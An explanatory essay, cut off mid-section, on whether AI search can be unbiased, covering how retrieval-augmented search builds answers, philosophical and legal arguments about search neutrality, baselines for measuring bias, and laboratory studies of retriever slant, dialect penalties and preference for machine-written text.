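# Can AI search be unbiased, and what oversight would it need?

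## How AI search produces an answer, and what bias in it means

AI search is a form of web search in which a language model answers a query in prose, using documents the system has just retrieved and usually citing them. ChatGPT search, Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI Overviews above Google's ordinary results work this way. Older search engines returned a list of links for the user to read. AI search also processes the pages and writes an answer from them, so the system's design largely determines which publishers and opinions the user sees. Researchers have begun to measure how evenly these systems treat different publishers and opinions, and governments in Europe and the United States have begun to write rules.

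Google has most of the very large audience for AI search. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), put AI Overviews at more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode, a conversational version of Google Search, at more than 1 billion. The two counts surely overlap, and by July Google had joined the products into one search experience, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. In the European Union, ChatGPT search averaged about 185.6 million monthly users over the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's compliance page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, up from 159.1 million over the six months to 31 March, as reported by Search Engine Journal. *Google Search*, a product rating by the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, reports that 75 per cent of American teens and tweens use AI answers in search results.

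A monthly user may have seen one AI answer or a hundred, depending a good deal on how they phrase their searches. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending American queries in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7 per cent of them. The rate was 64.7 per cent for queries phrased as questions and 9.5 per cent for the rest, which implies that only about one query in thirteen in their sample was a question. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, got AI answers to 67 per cent of their American queries in 2025. The two results are probably compatible, since the second study used a different mix of real searches.

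### From question to answer

Suppose someone asks an AI search engine whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. Economists have disagreed about this for decades, and respectable studies support either side, so a small influence at any stage of the search could shift the answer. The details about wages below are hypothetical, but the stages are those that companies and researchers describe.

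AI search uses retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. In RAG, a retriever first picks and ranks documents for the query. The system then passes them to the generator, the language model that writes the answer, and instructs it to rely on them. Google, which also calls this "grounding", says its AI features rely on the same index and ranking systems as the rest of its search engine.

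An AI search system first has to decide whether to search at all. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. If it does not search, the wage answer comes from training alone, misses whatever economists have published since, and has no retrieved pages to cite. Google similarly decides whether to show an overview. Google says it does so when the overview adds something to the ordinary results and confidence in its quality is high, but as Xu and colleagues point out, it does not publish the thresholds or the list of topics on which it withholds overviews. Those unpublished rules can change a great deal. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and again in 2025, and the share of Covid queries with an AI answer rose from 1 per cent to 66 per cent. Users cannot have caused the rise,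 since the queries were identical. Aral and colleagues link it to the change of American administration, but their evidence for this is little more than the timing.

Next the system rewrites the query. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein named CCR8, and ChatGPT sends a search partner the words "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". Saved memories can also change the query, so a user who once mentioned being vegan may ask for nearby restaurants and get a search for vegan ones. Google's systems send out several related queries at once, which it calls query fan-out. Its example for a lawn full of weeds includes one query about the best herbicides and another about removing weeds without chemicals, which will presumably find pages by people who disagree with each other. If the question is about the minimum wage, a rewrite to "minimum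 wage job losses" finds pages whose writers mostly assume the losses happen, while "minimum wage employment effects" finds a wider range of pages. A saved memory that the user owns a café might add "small business" to the query and bring up pages from trade associations.

Some systems search once, while others write queries and search repeatedly until they have found an answer. *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026) classes the second kind as agentic. Repetition could correct an early bias or make it worse, because each new query depends on the previous results.

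Retrieval itself runs on an index, a stored record of part of the web. The older method compares words: a standard formula named BM25 gives a page a higher score when the words of the query occur in it often, with more weight on rare words. Many newer retrievers use an embedder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between a query *q* and a document *d* is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

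cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The value is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embedders use hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. A query at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 against a page at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.80 against a page at (1, 0), so the first page ranks higher. The formula doesn't measure truth or balance. If "minimum wage" appeared mostly near "job losses" in the embedder's training text, pages about job losses may score higher on a minimum wage query for that reason alone.

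The answer also depends on what the index contains. A website that wants to appear in ChatGPT search has to allow OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects pages. ChatGPT also relies on outside search providers, and for business and education customers OpenAI may pass queries to Microsoft's Bing, in which case another company's index and ranking shape the answer. If an economics journal blocks the crawlers and a lobby group allows them, the answer can draw on the lobby group's pages but not the journal's.

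Ranking determines which of the candidates matter. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) explains that classic search combined relevance to the query with a measure of authority, such as PageRank, which treats a link to a page as a kind of endorsement. AI search often adds a reranker, another model that scores the candidates for relevance and credibility. OpenAI discloses only that it uses multiple factors in ranking. Google holds sources to a higher standard on what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" queries, where the quality of information is critical. Someone has to decide whether a question about wage policy belongs in that class, and whether a government budget office is more credible than a university department or a financial newspaper.

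The generator seldom works from whole pages. In the simplest systems, it receives only titles and snippets, the short extracts shown on a results page. Even in more elaborate systems, the software may shorten or ignore the pages it retrieves. This can distort a study's findings. If a study reports in one sentence that there were fewer jobs for teenagers and no change for adults, a snippet that ends at "teenagers" omits the finding about adults and makes the study appear to show only job losses.

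The generator then writes an answer from a prompt containing the user's question and the selected passages. Its training still influences what it writes, and Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Search Engines in the AI Era*, note that researchers have had limited success in confining a model to the documents it is given. The choice of opening sentence can also bias the answer at this stage. For example, "Most studies find small effects, though some economists warn of losses" and "Raising the minimum wage can cost jobs, though some studies find small effects" could be based on the same six sources.

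Citations come last, and they are a poor guide to which sources shaped the answer. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) stresses that retrieval, citation and use are separate stages: a system may visit a page without citing it, or cite a page that had little effect on the text. If the wage answer draws on a trade association's figures but links to a newspaper that reprinted them, the user has no way to see that an interested group produced them. Companies also decide how prominent the links are. In May 2026, Google changed how it displays them, as Budaraju (2026) announced in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*. OpenAI advises users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer, which is sound advice and an acknowledgment that the source may not support it.

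### One answer in place of a list

Ordinary search has never been neutral either. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) traces bias in search to how engines rank pages, how they present results and how users read them, and most users favour the top results. But a list of results can at least show users that sources disagree. Someone who searches for the minimum wage may see links to a restaurant association, a trade union, a newspaper and a university, and recognise one or two of them. They can then open two that disagree, though few people do.

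A single written answer shows users that sources disagree only if the generator includes the disagreement. Aral and colleagues describe the change as one from navigation to synthesis, delivered in one voice. One participant interviewed by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that the answer seemed to conform to the question, although the sources it cited had covered both the negatives and the positives. Google still lists results below its overview, but the list is an imperfect check. In the study by Xu and colleagues, nearly 30 per cent of the domains that overviews cited did not appear among the first-page results for the same query, so a user who scrolls down to compare is partly looking at different sources.

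The comparison can also favour the written answer. A person who would have clicked only the top link, and read only the restaurant association's page, might get both sides from a well-made paragraph. Whether AI search narrows or widens what people see therefore depends on what its answers include in practice and on how people used search results before.

### What counts as bias

From here on, bias means a systematic departure from a stated baseline, whether or not anyone intended it. The baseline is the standard of balance used to judge an answer, such as equal space for each side, or space in proportion to votes or to the weight of evidence.

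A small calculation separates bias from random error. Put the wage question to a system *n* times, and let *x*ᵢ be the share of answer number *i* that argues for job losses. With a baseline *B*,

bias = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n* − *B*

while random error is the scatter of the individual answers around their own average. Say the baseline is equal space, or 50 per cent. A system whose answers all fall between 60 and 70 per cent, with an average of 65, has a bias of 15 points and little random error. Another system might swing between 20 and 80 per cent and average exactly 50. It has no bias on this measure, though many of its users will get a lopsided answer. More repetitions give a steadier average and so reduce the effect of random error, but they do nothing to bias. This is why one screenshot of a slanted answer proves little, and why researchers who want to show bias have to send the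 same query many times.

The number also depends on *B*. If the evidence on wages warranted giving 70 per cent of the space to job losses, the system that averages 65 would be 5 points off in the other direction, even though its answers were the same. People disagree about which baseline is right.

Fabrication, which much of the literature classes as "hallucination", is a different fault from bias. It covers invented studies, made-up quotations, and claims with no basis in the cited source. A system that invented studies for both sides equally often would fabricate without bias. An answer can also be biased by what it leaves out, even if every sentence is true and correctly cited. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sources and the faithfulness of the claims are largely independent, so a company should not expect more credible sources to make the claims more faithful.

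### The forms it takes

Several overlapping forms of bias recur in the research. Source bias favours some publishers over others, as when the wage answer cites newspapers throughout and never an economics journal. Part of it may be source preference, a model's tendency to favour information because of who published it, even when the content is the same. Political bias favours a party or an ideology, as when the answer presents the union's numbers as findings and the employers' as claims. Commercial bias favours sellers, as when a café owner asks how to cope with a higher wage bill and gets advice drawn from payroll-software firms' blogs.

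Language bias occurs when the same question, asked in Polish and in English, leads to different conclusions because the retriever found different pages or the generator handled them differently. Geographic bias is related, and occurs when, for example, a user in Nairobi asks about the minimum wage and gets an answer based on studies of American fast-food restaurants.

Bias towards the user's wording is the tendency to agree with the slant of a question, so that "why does the minimum wage destroy jobs?" and "why is the minimum wage good for workers?" each get an answer that agrees. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues observed 21 expert users of Perplexity, Bing Copilot and YouChat, and 19 complained of one-sided answers to debate questions. But some of the questions took the form "Why should zoos not exist?", which asks for the reasons on one side, and a system that supplies them has arguably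 done its job. Its answer counts as bias only against a baseline that requires both sides whether or not the user asked for them. The issue may grow as people write longer queries, which leave more room for their assumptions. Pichai, in *Q4 earnings call*, reported that queries in AI Mode are three times as long as traditional searches.

False confidence means stating a claim as settled when the evidence is mixed, such as saying "raising the minimum wage reduces employment" without mentioning that economists disagree. It fits the definition of bias if the baseline is the degree of certainty the evidence supports. In the same interviews, 16 of the 21 users objected to it, and one compared the tone to a "God Voice". The interviews suggest that experts notice false confidence in their own fields, where they already know what an answer has left out. But interviews with 21 people cannot establish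 how often it occurs, and the products have changed since.

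## Can any search system be neutral? The arguments

The dispute over neutral search is older than AI search. Adam and Shivaun Raff started Foundem, a British price-comparison site, in 2005. On 26 June 2006, Google changed its ranking algorithm and Foundem dropped from the top three results to a rank in the 70s. It stayed near the top on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines, so the site had probably not become worse. The Raffs then founded a movement for "search neutrality", the principle that a search engine should rank pages by relevance alone. They also took their case to the European Union, which eventually fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service over competitors such as Foundem.

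The Raffs assumed that Google could have been neutral. The philosopher Milo Phillips-Brown retells their story and argues that no search engine could be neutral. In *Algorithmic neutrality*, Phillips-Brown (2023) makes the same claim about systems that answer a query directly.

### The argument from relevance

Phillips-Brown starts with ordinary cases, such as a tour guide who keeps taking visitors to shops that pay her a commission. The guide is not neutral, because the commission has nothing to do with showing people the local attractions. In general, a system is neutral only if values foreign to its aim play no part in what it delivers. Most writers on search think its aim is relevance. Google also aims to make money, but Phillips-Brown follows the philosopher Jessie Munton in treating profit as an aim of the companies that run search engines, not part of what a search engine is for. Similarly,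 a photocopier is still for copying even if it is designed not to copy banknotes.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. A search engine is neutral only if nothing except relevance affects how it ranks pages.
2. Relevance has several dimensions, and a page can do well on one and badly on another.
3. No weighting of these dimensions is privileged. The idea of relevance doesn't settle how much each should count.
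4. An engine cannot rank pages that differ in this way without some weighting.
5. Values other than relevance must therefore fix the weighting, and the engine is not neutral.

His example is a search for "hurricane" that finds two pages. A detailed page explains how hurricanes form, describes the unremarkable Hurricane Hortense, and discusses forest fires. A brief page covers Hurricane Katrina and tornadoes. The detailed page is more informative, but the brief page covers a more salient storm, one that people talk about more, and tornadoes are more similar to hurricanes than forest fires are.

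Some invented scores show how much depends on the weighting. Give the detailed page 0.8 for informativeness and 0.2 for salience, and the brief page 0.4 and 0.8. If informativeness has weight *w* and salience has the rest, then

detailed page = 0.8*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.2 + 0.6*w*

brief page = 0.4*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*) = 0.8 − 0.4*w*

The detailed page comes first if *w* is above 0.6, and the brief page does if it is below. Equal weighting, which may look like the neutral choice, gives a result that depends on how someone has counted the dimensions, and relevance doesn't settle that count either. With two dimensions, equal weights put the brief page ahead by 0.6 to 0.5. If an engineer splits informativeness into breadth and depth, and each page keeps its informativeness score on both, three equal weights put the detailed page ahead by 0.6 to about 0.53.

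Philosophers are most likely to contest the third premise. Some deny that multiple dimensions of relevance ever make two pages incomparable. They think one page is always more relevant than the other, or exactly as relevant, even if nobody can tell which. If they are right, a neutral search engine is possible in principle. But its engineers could not know whether they had found the right weights, so little would change in practice.

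A different objection is that the searcher's purpose determines the weighting. Phillips-Brown illustrates it with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. The priest was asking about his motives, but Sutton took the question to be about his choice of target. If two people typed the same question into a search engine, one wanting to know about motives and the other about targets, different pages would be relevant to each. Phillips-Brown accepts this but denies that every purpose is so definite. A child who searches for hurricanes out of curiosity has no particular aspect in mind, so her purpose doesn't determine whether Katrina matters more than how storms form.

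The reply works because it requires only that some searches be open-ended, and many obviously are. But the objection does make the problem smaller. An AI search system with a long question, a few follow-ups and a saved memory has more evidence of what the user wants than an engine given only the word "hurricane". How much this helps depends on how well the system infers what the user wants.

Picking at random would not let an engine avoid the choice. Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws lots among all the candidates, each has a one-in-six chance, but there is a two-in-three chance that a Republican gets the interview. If it draws lots between the parties, then among the chosen party's candidates, each party has an even chance, but each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican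 one in eight. The newspaper has to decide whether to be neutral between candidates or between parties.

Unlike a ranking, a written answer can merge the two hurricane pages into a single paragraph. But it still has to open with something and give each subject a certain amount of space, so it weights the subjects through emphasis instead.

### Which complaints of bias survive

If every search engine lets in outside values, accusing any of them of bias may seem pointless. The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, whom Phillips-Brown quotes, holds that such an accusation assumes there is an unbiased judgment of relevance, and that none is available. Phillips-Brown answers by separating two ways outside values can affect a ranking.

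Outside values *override* relevance when they lead an engine to put a less relevant page above a more relevant one. They *supplement* relevance when they decide the order of pages whose relevance is incomparable. Only supplementing is inevitable. For the query "LeBron James", a page about the basketball player is more relevant on every dimension than Phillips-Brown's academic website, and no engine has to rank the website first. The European case against Google alleged overriding, claiming that Google put its own shopping pages above more relevant ones to make money. The impossibility argument is no defence against that charge.

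A search engine is sometimes right to override relevance, as when it refuses to return child abuse material to people who search for it. Supplementing relevance is sometimes objectionable. Users can't sensibly complain just because an outside value broke the tie between two pages, but they can reasonably object if that value was the company's revenue. For this reason Phillips-Brown calls neutrality a false ideal and wants people to argue about which values should affect results, and how.

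Companies can also promise something narrower than full neutrality. Sundar Pichai told Congress in 2018 that Google delivers results "in a neutral way", which cannot be literally true, but Google could truthfully say that it gives no weight to political values in particular. Phillips-Brown calls this local neutrality and thinks it possible. Even so, a party could have grounds for complaint. Suppose an engine gives salience a heavy weight for non-political reasons. A small, little-known party will then rank low, which will keep it obscure. Unless its pages are less relevant on any weighting, the party can fairly object that the engineers could equally well have given salience less weight.

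### Search neutrality as a rule for regulators

The legal scholar James Grimmelmann objected to search neutrality on different grounds. A law needs a standard that a regulator can apply, and in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010), he found eight meanings of the term in the literature and rejected them all. He calls only some of the eight incoherent, although people often summarise his case as showing that neutrality itself is incoherent. Equal treatment of all websites is incoherent, he says, because people use search engines to tell websites apart. He calls relevance, the standard that the Raffs proposed and Phillips-Brown analyses, too vague to enforce. Objectivity, in the sense of returning only "good" results, would let officials decide what users may see.

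He also considers the demand that an engine add no bias of its own. In a passage quoted on the blog The Technium, he replies that such an engine would merely reproduce the biases of the web, which is heavily commercial and full of spam. The reply also applies to AI search, because a generator that averaged whatever its retriever found would favour whoever had published the most pages.

In an extract collected by Goldman (2011) in *Grimmelmann on "Search Neutrality"*, Grimmelmann asked why Yahoo's opinion of Foundem should count for more than Google's. This is a fair point about the evidence from rival engines, since Yahoo may have ranked Foundem too high, but it doesn't help Google if Google's motive was to promote its own service. Grimmelmann's scepticism about neutrality is compatible with the European fine, because that was an antitrust fine and he accepted antitrust as a legitimate concern.

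Others thought that search should not be left to the companies just because there was no perfect standard. Introna and Nissenbaum, in *Shaping the Web* (2000), argued that search engines systematically exclude some kinds of site, partly by design and partly by accident, and doubted that the market would correct this. They regarded the web as a public good, as *Does Google shape what we know?* explains, and competition between engines does not necessarily draw attention to less visible sites. They proposed public oversight of search engines and full disclosure of ranking algorithms.

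Fully disclosing how a search engine ranks pages has serious drawbacks. Granka, who worked at Google at the time, argued in *The Politics of Search* (2010) that disclosure would help spammers more than ordinary users, few of whom would ever look up why a page ranked where it did. She added that competitors might copy the best algorithm. A site that one engine ranked low would then rank low on all of them, whereas Foundem at least kept its place on Yahoo.

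The case for oversight doesn't depend on full disclosure, however. *Federal Search Commission?* (Bracha and Pasquale, 2008) made the legal argument for regulating search. In his testimony to a US House committee, *Internet Nondiscrimination Principles for Competition Policy Online*, Pasquale (2008) asked for "qualified transparency", under which at least some outsiders could inspect an engine's workings. Granka's point about spammers has little force if inspectors are bound to secrecy.

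Pasquale also explained why he did not expect users to leave a biased engine. A new engine has to pay high fixed costs before it has any users, an established one improves with every search it handles, and people search out of habit. More importantly, users can rarely detect a subtle bias. If Google gave its subsidiary YouTube a higher authority score than competing video sites, the score might be justified, but nobody outside the company could check. His last reason, which bears most directly on AI search, is that someone who looks up "net neutrality" may have no settled view of what they want to find, so the results help to form their interests and opinions. Phillips-Brown's curious child is in the same position. The searches in which the engine has the most discretion over what is relevant are also those in which users are least able to judge the results, and perhaps most open to influence.

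Goldman, a critic of regulation, objected in *Pasquale & Bracha on Regulating Search Engines* that Bracha and Pasquale concentrated on deliberate, manual suppression of particular websites. If most bias comes from general design choices, a commission that looked for such suppression would miss it.

### The search engine as an adviser

Grimmelmann later offered his own theory in *What to Do About Google?*, a column in Communications of the ACM that sets out three views of what a search engine is. If it is a conduit, like a telephone network, it owes websites equal treatment. If it is an editor, like a newspaper's, its rankings are its own opinions and others have no right to interfere with them. Grimmelmann prefers to think of it as an adviser, like a hotel concierge whom guests ask about restaurants. A concierge may recommend a diner over a celebrated French restaurant to a guest who wants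 a grilled cheese sandwich, but he may not recommend the French restaurant because its chef bribed him.

In *Speech Engines* (2014), Grimmelmann derives two duties from this: users should have access to good search engines, and those engines should be loyal to them. He argues that there is no absolute standard of correct rankings, so a website's owner cannot sue merely because they disagree with its ranking, but that a search engine must not deliberately mislead users about its own assessment of relevance. In *Speech Engines Goes Gold* (2014), a note on the article's publication, he likewise says that dishonesty is a basis for regulation but disagreement is not.

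The rule is attractive because a regulator can apply it without deciding which page is most relevant. The regulator compares what the company showed with what the company itself believed to be best. Grimmelmann thought the US Federal Trade Commission asked the right question when it closed its investigation of Google in January 2013. The commission concluded that the changes rivals complained of could plausibly count as improvements for users, and he took this to mean that Google had not knowingly shown people worse results than it could have.

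The rule depends on evidence of what the company believed, and that evidence is held inside the company. Enforcing the adviser theory therefore seems to require some of the inspection that Pasquale wanted. The theory also doesn't cover unintended bias. In AI search, a company would be at fault if it secretly told its generator to leave out pages its retriever had ranked highest, but not if a slant came from the training data and no one at the company had noticed it, although the effect on users could be the same.

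### Political neutrality

The arguments so far concern relevance. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that it is impossible in theory, and at least for now in practice, for a language model to avoid favouring some political viewpoints over others.

Fisher and colleagues give several theoretical reasons to doubt that neutrality is possible. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some political views reject. The midpoint between left and right isn't neutral either, because moderation is a political position. Silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger, so a model that declines to discuss a conflict may still affect it. These three points are persuasive. They also argue that nobody can fully verify neutrality, since the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. That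 is a problem for auditors, but a system could be neutral even if nobody could confirm it.

In practice, they say, human choices shape a model at every stage. Its training texts lean one way or another, and so may the people whose ratings developers use to refine it. They also point out that a model's output varies by chance, so even a model that was neutral on average would sometimes give a slanted answer. However, that variation is random error rather than bias.

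They are also unsure whether people should want neutrality. Neutrality respects users' right to make up their own minds, and it suits questions on which reasonable people disagree. But many users prefer a model that agrees with them, a survey of every viewpoint can overwhelm a reader, and the quality of information may differ between political camps. If it does, a model might have to include worse information to treat the camps alike.

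Despite their paper's title, Fisher and colleagues propose eight practical techniques for approximating neutrality. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

### Four baselines for one question

Raz's point implies that one system can be less biased than another even if neither is perfectly neutral, just as one road can be straighter than another even if neither is perfectly straight. But any such comparison needs a baseline.

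Suppose someone asks a search system whether banning cars from the centre of a town would hurt its shops. Four baselines give four different figures for how much of the answer should go to the view that it would not hurt them.

Equal space gives 50 per cent to the view that the ban will not harm shops. Suppose a survey finds that 30 per cent of residents expect no harm. A baseline of public opinion gives that view 30 per cent. Suppose also that researchers have studied 20 similar towns, with equally good methods, and found no harm to shops in 16 of them. A baseline of expert evidence gives it 80 per cent. Now suppose the user is a shopkeeper who is preparing to oppose the ban at a public meeting and has asked for the strongest objections. Her purpose might call for 90 per cent on objections and 10 per cent on the replies she should expect.

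The table shows the bias of three possible answers relative to each baseline, in percentage points. A plus sign means the answer gives too much space to the "no harm" view.

| Baseline | Space due to "no harm" | Answer with 60% | Answer with 90% | Answer with 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 50% | +10 | +40 | +45 |
| Public opinion | 30% | +30 | +60 | +65 |
| Expert evidence | 80% | −20 | +10 | +15 |
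| User's purpose | 10% | +50 | +80 | +85 |

The answer with 90 per cent is closer to all four baselines than the one with 95 per cent, so anyone who accepts any of them has to agree that it is less biased. Comparing 60 with 90 per cent is harder, because the answer with 60 per cent is closer to three of the baselines but the one with 90 per cent is closer to the expert evidence. Counting baselines won't settle which matters more. In this example, any two different answers between 10 and 80 per cent will also divide the baselines, because moving closer to the evidence means moving further from the shopkeeper's purpose. Perfect neutrality may be impossible, but some systems are still plainly more biased than others. When the baselines disagree, people have to choose one before they can say which answer is less biased.

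Each baseline has difficulties. Equal space depends on how many sides there are. If someone adds the view that only furniture shops would suffer, each side's share drops from a half to a third, much as in the newspaper's lottery. Public opinion depends on who is asked, and residents may be wrong about shop takings. Using expert evidence means someone has to judge the studies, since 16 poor ones needn't outweigh 4 good ones. The user's purpose is often unknown, and a system that follows it closely will tend to give people more of what they already believe.

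### False balance

The choice between baselines matters most when the evidence is lopsided. False balance means giving a poorly supported claim as much room or respect as a well supported one, so that readers think the matter is more open than it is. Fisher and colleagues call it "both-sidesism" and list it among the risks of presenting opposing views equally. If an answer on whether smoking causes lung cancer gave half its space to doubters, it would mislead readers even if every sentence accurately reported what somebody believes. That answer would be unbiased when measured against a baseline of equal space, which is a good reason not to use that baseline for such a question.

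Whether the town *should* ban cars is partly a question of value. It depends on facts about shops and air quality, but also on how much quiet streets matter compared with easy access for people who can't walk far. Traffic researchers can supply the facts, but their agreement on how to weigh quiet against access would carry no special authority. An answer that reported their preference as the correct view would present a value judgment as a finding. For such questions, it makes more sense to set out the main positions fairly, in equal space or in some proportion to how many people hold them.

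Most political questions mix the two kinds, and a good answer would state plainly what the evidence shows about shops and then describe the disagreement about what the town should value. Somebody still has to decide which questions the evidence has settled. Treating a question as settled too early is the opposite error, false confidence, and the people whose views are shut out will see political bias. They will sometimes be wrong, because if one party's factual claims are less accurate than another's, an answer that follows the evidence will contradict that party more often and look partisan on a count of favourable sentences.

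## Laboratory experiments on where bias enters

When an answer leans one way, a user can't tell whether the retriever found slanted pages or the generator slanted balanced ones. Researchers can find out by building a small search system and changing one part while keeping the rest the same. But these experiments are not fully realistic. Researchers mostly use models whose weights anyone can download, which tend to be smaller and older than the ones in commercial search. They also often replace the written answer with a multiple-choice question because it is easier to score.

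### The wording of the query

In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested whether a retriever returns different news articles when a question is phrased from the left or the right. They took about 17,000 articles, half from the left and half from the right, from AllSides, a site that labels American news by political leaning. A language model then wrote pairs of left- and right-leaning queries, with both queries in a pair covering the same angle of the same story. For a proposal to raise the American minimum wage to $10.10, the left-leaning query on economics was about benefits to low-income workers, and the right-leaning one was about job losses and costs to small businesses. The experiment used 3,723 such pairs.

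The measure of slant is the lean of the top *k* articles, with *k* set to 10 in the main test:

lean = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / *k*

A query that returns five right-leaning articles, three left-leaning ones and two from the centre has a lean of +0.2. The gap for a pair of queries is the lean of the right-wing query minus the lean of the left-wing one. It can range from −2 to +2, and an average of zero would mean that the slant of the wording made no difference.

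All six retrievers had a gap in the direction of the user's politics. The average gap ranged from 0.023 for two open embedders, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and Octen-Embedding-8B, to 0.045 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Swapping one left-leaning article in the top ten for a right-leaning one changes the lean by 0.2, so a gap of 0.045 amounts to one such swap in every four or five pairs of queries, which few users would notice.

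Tang and colleagues got similar results with questions posted on two political forums on Reddit, with gaps from 0.024 to 0.062 for the five embedder-based retrievers. But these questions were not matched, and liberals and conservatives ask about different subjects. When the researchers adjusted for the words each side tends to use, two of the five gaps became small enough that they could be due to chance. In the matched pairs, the gap remained for every retriever after the same adjustment.

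Retrievers can also do worse when a question is written in dialect. They aren't doing their job in that case, as they arguably are when they follow the slant of a query like the one about why zoos should not exist. Tang and colleagues also took 4,999 medical questions from an online service, rewrote them with features of African American Language, and had six retrievers search 112,165 doctors' replies for the one that answered each question. All six ranked the right reply lower for the rewritten questions, although the medical content was the same. The automatic rewriting added some noise, which probably exaggerates the gap, but the retrievers also did worse on questions that patients had written in the dialect themselves.

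Translating the queries back into mainstream English did not close the gap. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) distinguish between biases that arise from how a query and a document interact and those that arise from how the retriever encodes the document as a list of numbers. Rewriting a query can change how well it matches a document, but it is a limited repair because it doesn't change the document's encoding.

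### Machine-written text

Several retrievers favour text written by language models. To measure this, researchers use a model to rewrite each passage in a collection without changing its meaning, put both versions in the collection and see which one the retriever ranks higher. Researchers call this preference "source bias", although it has nothing to do with who published the text.

One explanation rests on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict. If a language model gives the words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

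perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*)

If every word in a text has a probability of one in four, the text has a perplexity of 4. If every word has a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Language models mostly write words to which they assign a high probability, so their text tends to have low perplexity.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, argued that retrievers wrongly give higher relevance scores to documents with low perplexity. They had Llama 2, a model from Meta, rewrite documents at several temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. At lower temperatures, perplexity fell and relevance scores from the retriever ANCE rose, and the correlation between the two was stronger than −0.8 in all three collections. Human annotators found few differences in quality between the rewritten versions.

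Wang and colleagues then estimated the causal effect of perplexity for six retrievers on the three collections. The effect was negative and statistically significant in 10 of the 18 cases. This is moderate evidence, and it depends on the assumption that machine rewriting changes a document's score only through perplexity. If rewriting also makes the vocabulary more specific, for example, and retrievers score specific vocabulary higher, the estimated effect of perplexity will wrongly include the effect of vocabulary.

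Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, noticed that earlier studies had tested retrievers only after their final training, which usually uses MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries paired with passages that people marked as relevant. They compared the same retrievers before and after this training. One of them, Contriever, favoured human text at first. On a set of 300 scientific claims, its top result was the right human passage for 27.7 per cent of queries and the machine rewrite for 22.7 per cent. After training on MS MARCO, the figures were 24.0 and 31.0 per cent. As a percentage of the average of the two figures, the human passage's lead went from +19.9 to −25.5.

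Their other results show that MS MARCO training does not push every retriever the same way. After this training, four retrievers tested on two collections favoured machine text in seven of the eight cases. But in three of the eight, the training had moved the retriever towards human text. Two of these retrievers still favoured machine text, though less strongly than before, and the third ended up favouring human text. Training on a different set of human-written passages made all four retrievers favour human text, so the choice of training data clearly matters a great deal.

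Xion and Nejdl also tested perplexity directly. For each pair of passages, they checked whether the more predictable one, meaning the one with lower perplexity under the retriever's own encoder, also got the higher relevance score. It did about half the time, as it would by chance. For Contriever on the scientific claims, the rate was 42.2 per cent before MS MARCO training and 46.1 per cent after.

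*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) helps reconcile the two views. The study tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on every collection, though a few of the 70 differences could have been due to chance. The retrievers trained in other ways gave mixed results.

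In MS MARCO, the passages that people had marked as relevant had lower perplexity and slightly rarer words than the rest of the collection. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever trained to identify relevant passages can therefore learn surface features that are also typical of machine text. On this account, low perplexity is one of several cues that training can teach. It is a weak cue on its own. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation between perplexity and relevance score was between −0.033 and −0.021.

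An experiment by Huang and colleagues supports this account. They trained some retrievers with irrelevant examples taken from passages relevant to other queries, so that the relevant and irrelevant examples had a similar style. These retrievers had an average preference for machine text of 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.097 for retrievers trained on a more usual mix of examples. But they also ranked relevant passages less well. Huang and colleagues call the training labels a plausible contributor to the preference but not its only cause, which fits the evidence.

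Many of the retrievers in these three studies are several years old, and search companies publish little about how they train their own. The general-purpose embedders that Huang and colleagues tested are probably closer to what a search company would use now, and some of those favoured human-written text on most collections. AI search engines may therefore not all prefer machine-written pages.

### The publisher's name

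Once the retriever has picked its documents, the generator usually sees who published each one. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the publisher's name alone affects what a model chooses. They gave twelve models two news stories with the same content under different outlets' names and asked which met higher journalistic standards. They varied the order to cancel out any preference for the first story. A model that judged only the content would choose each outlet about half the time.

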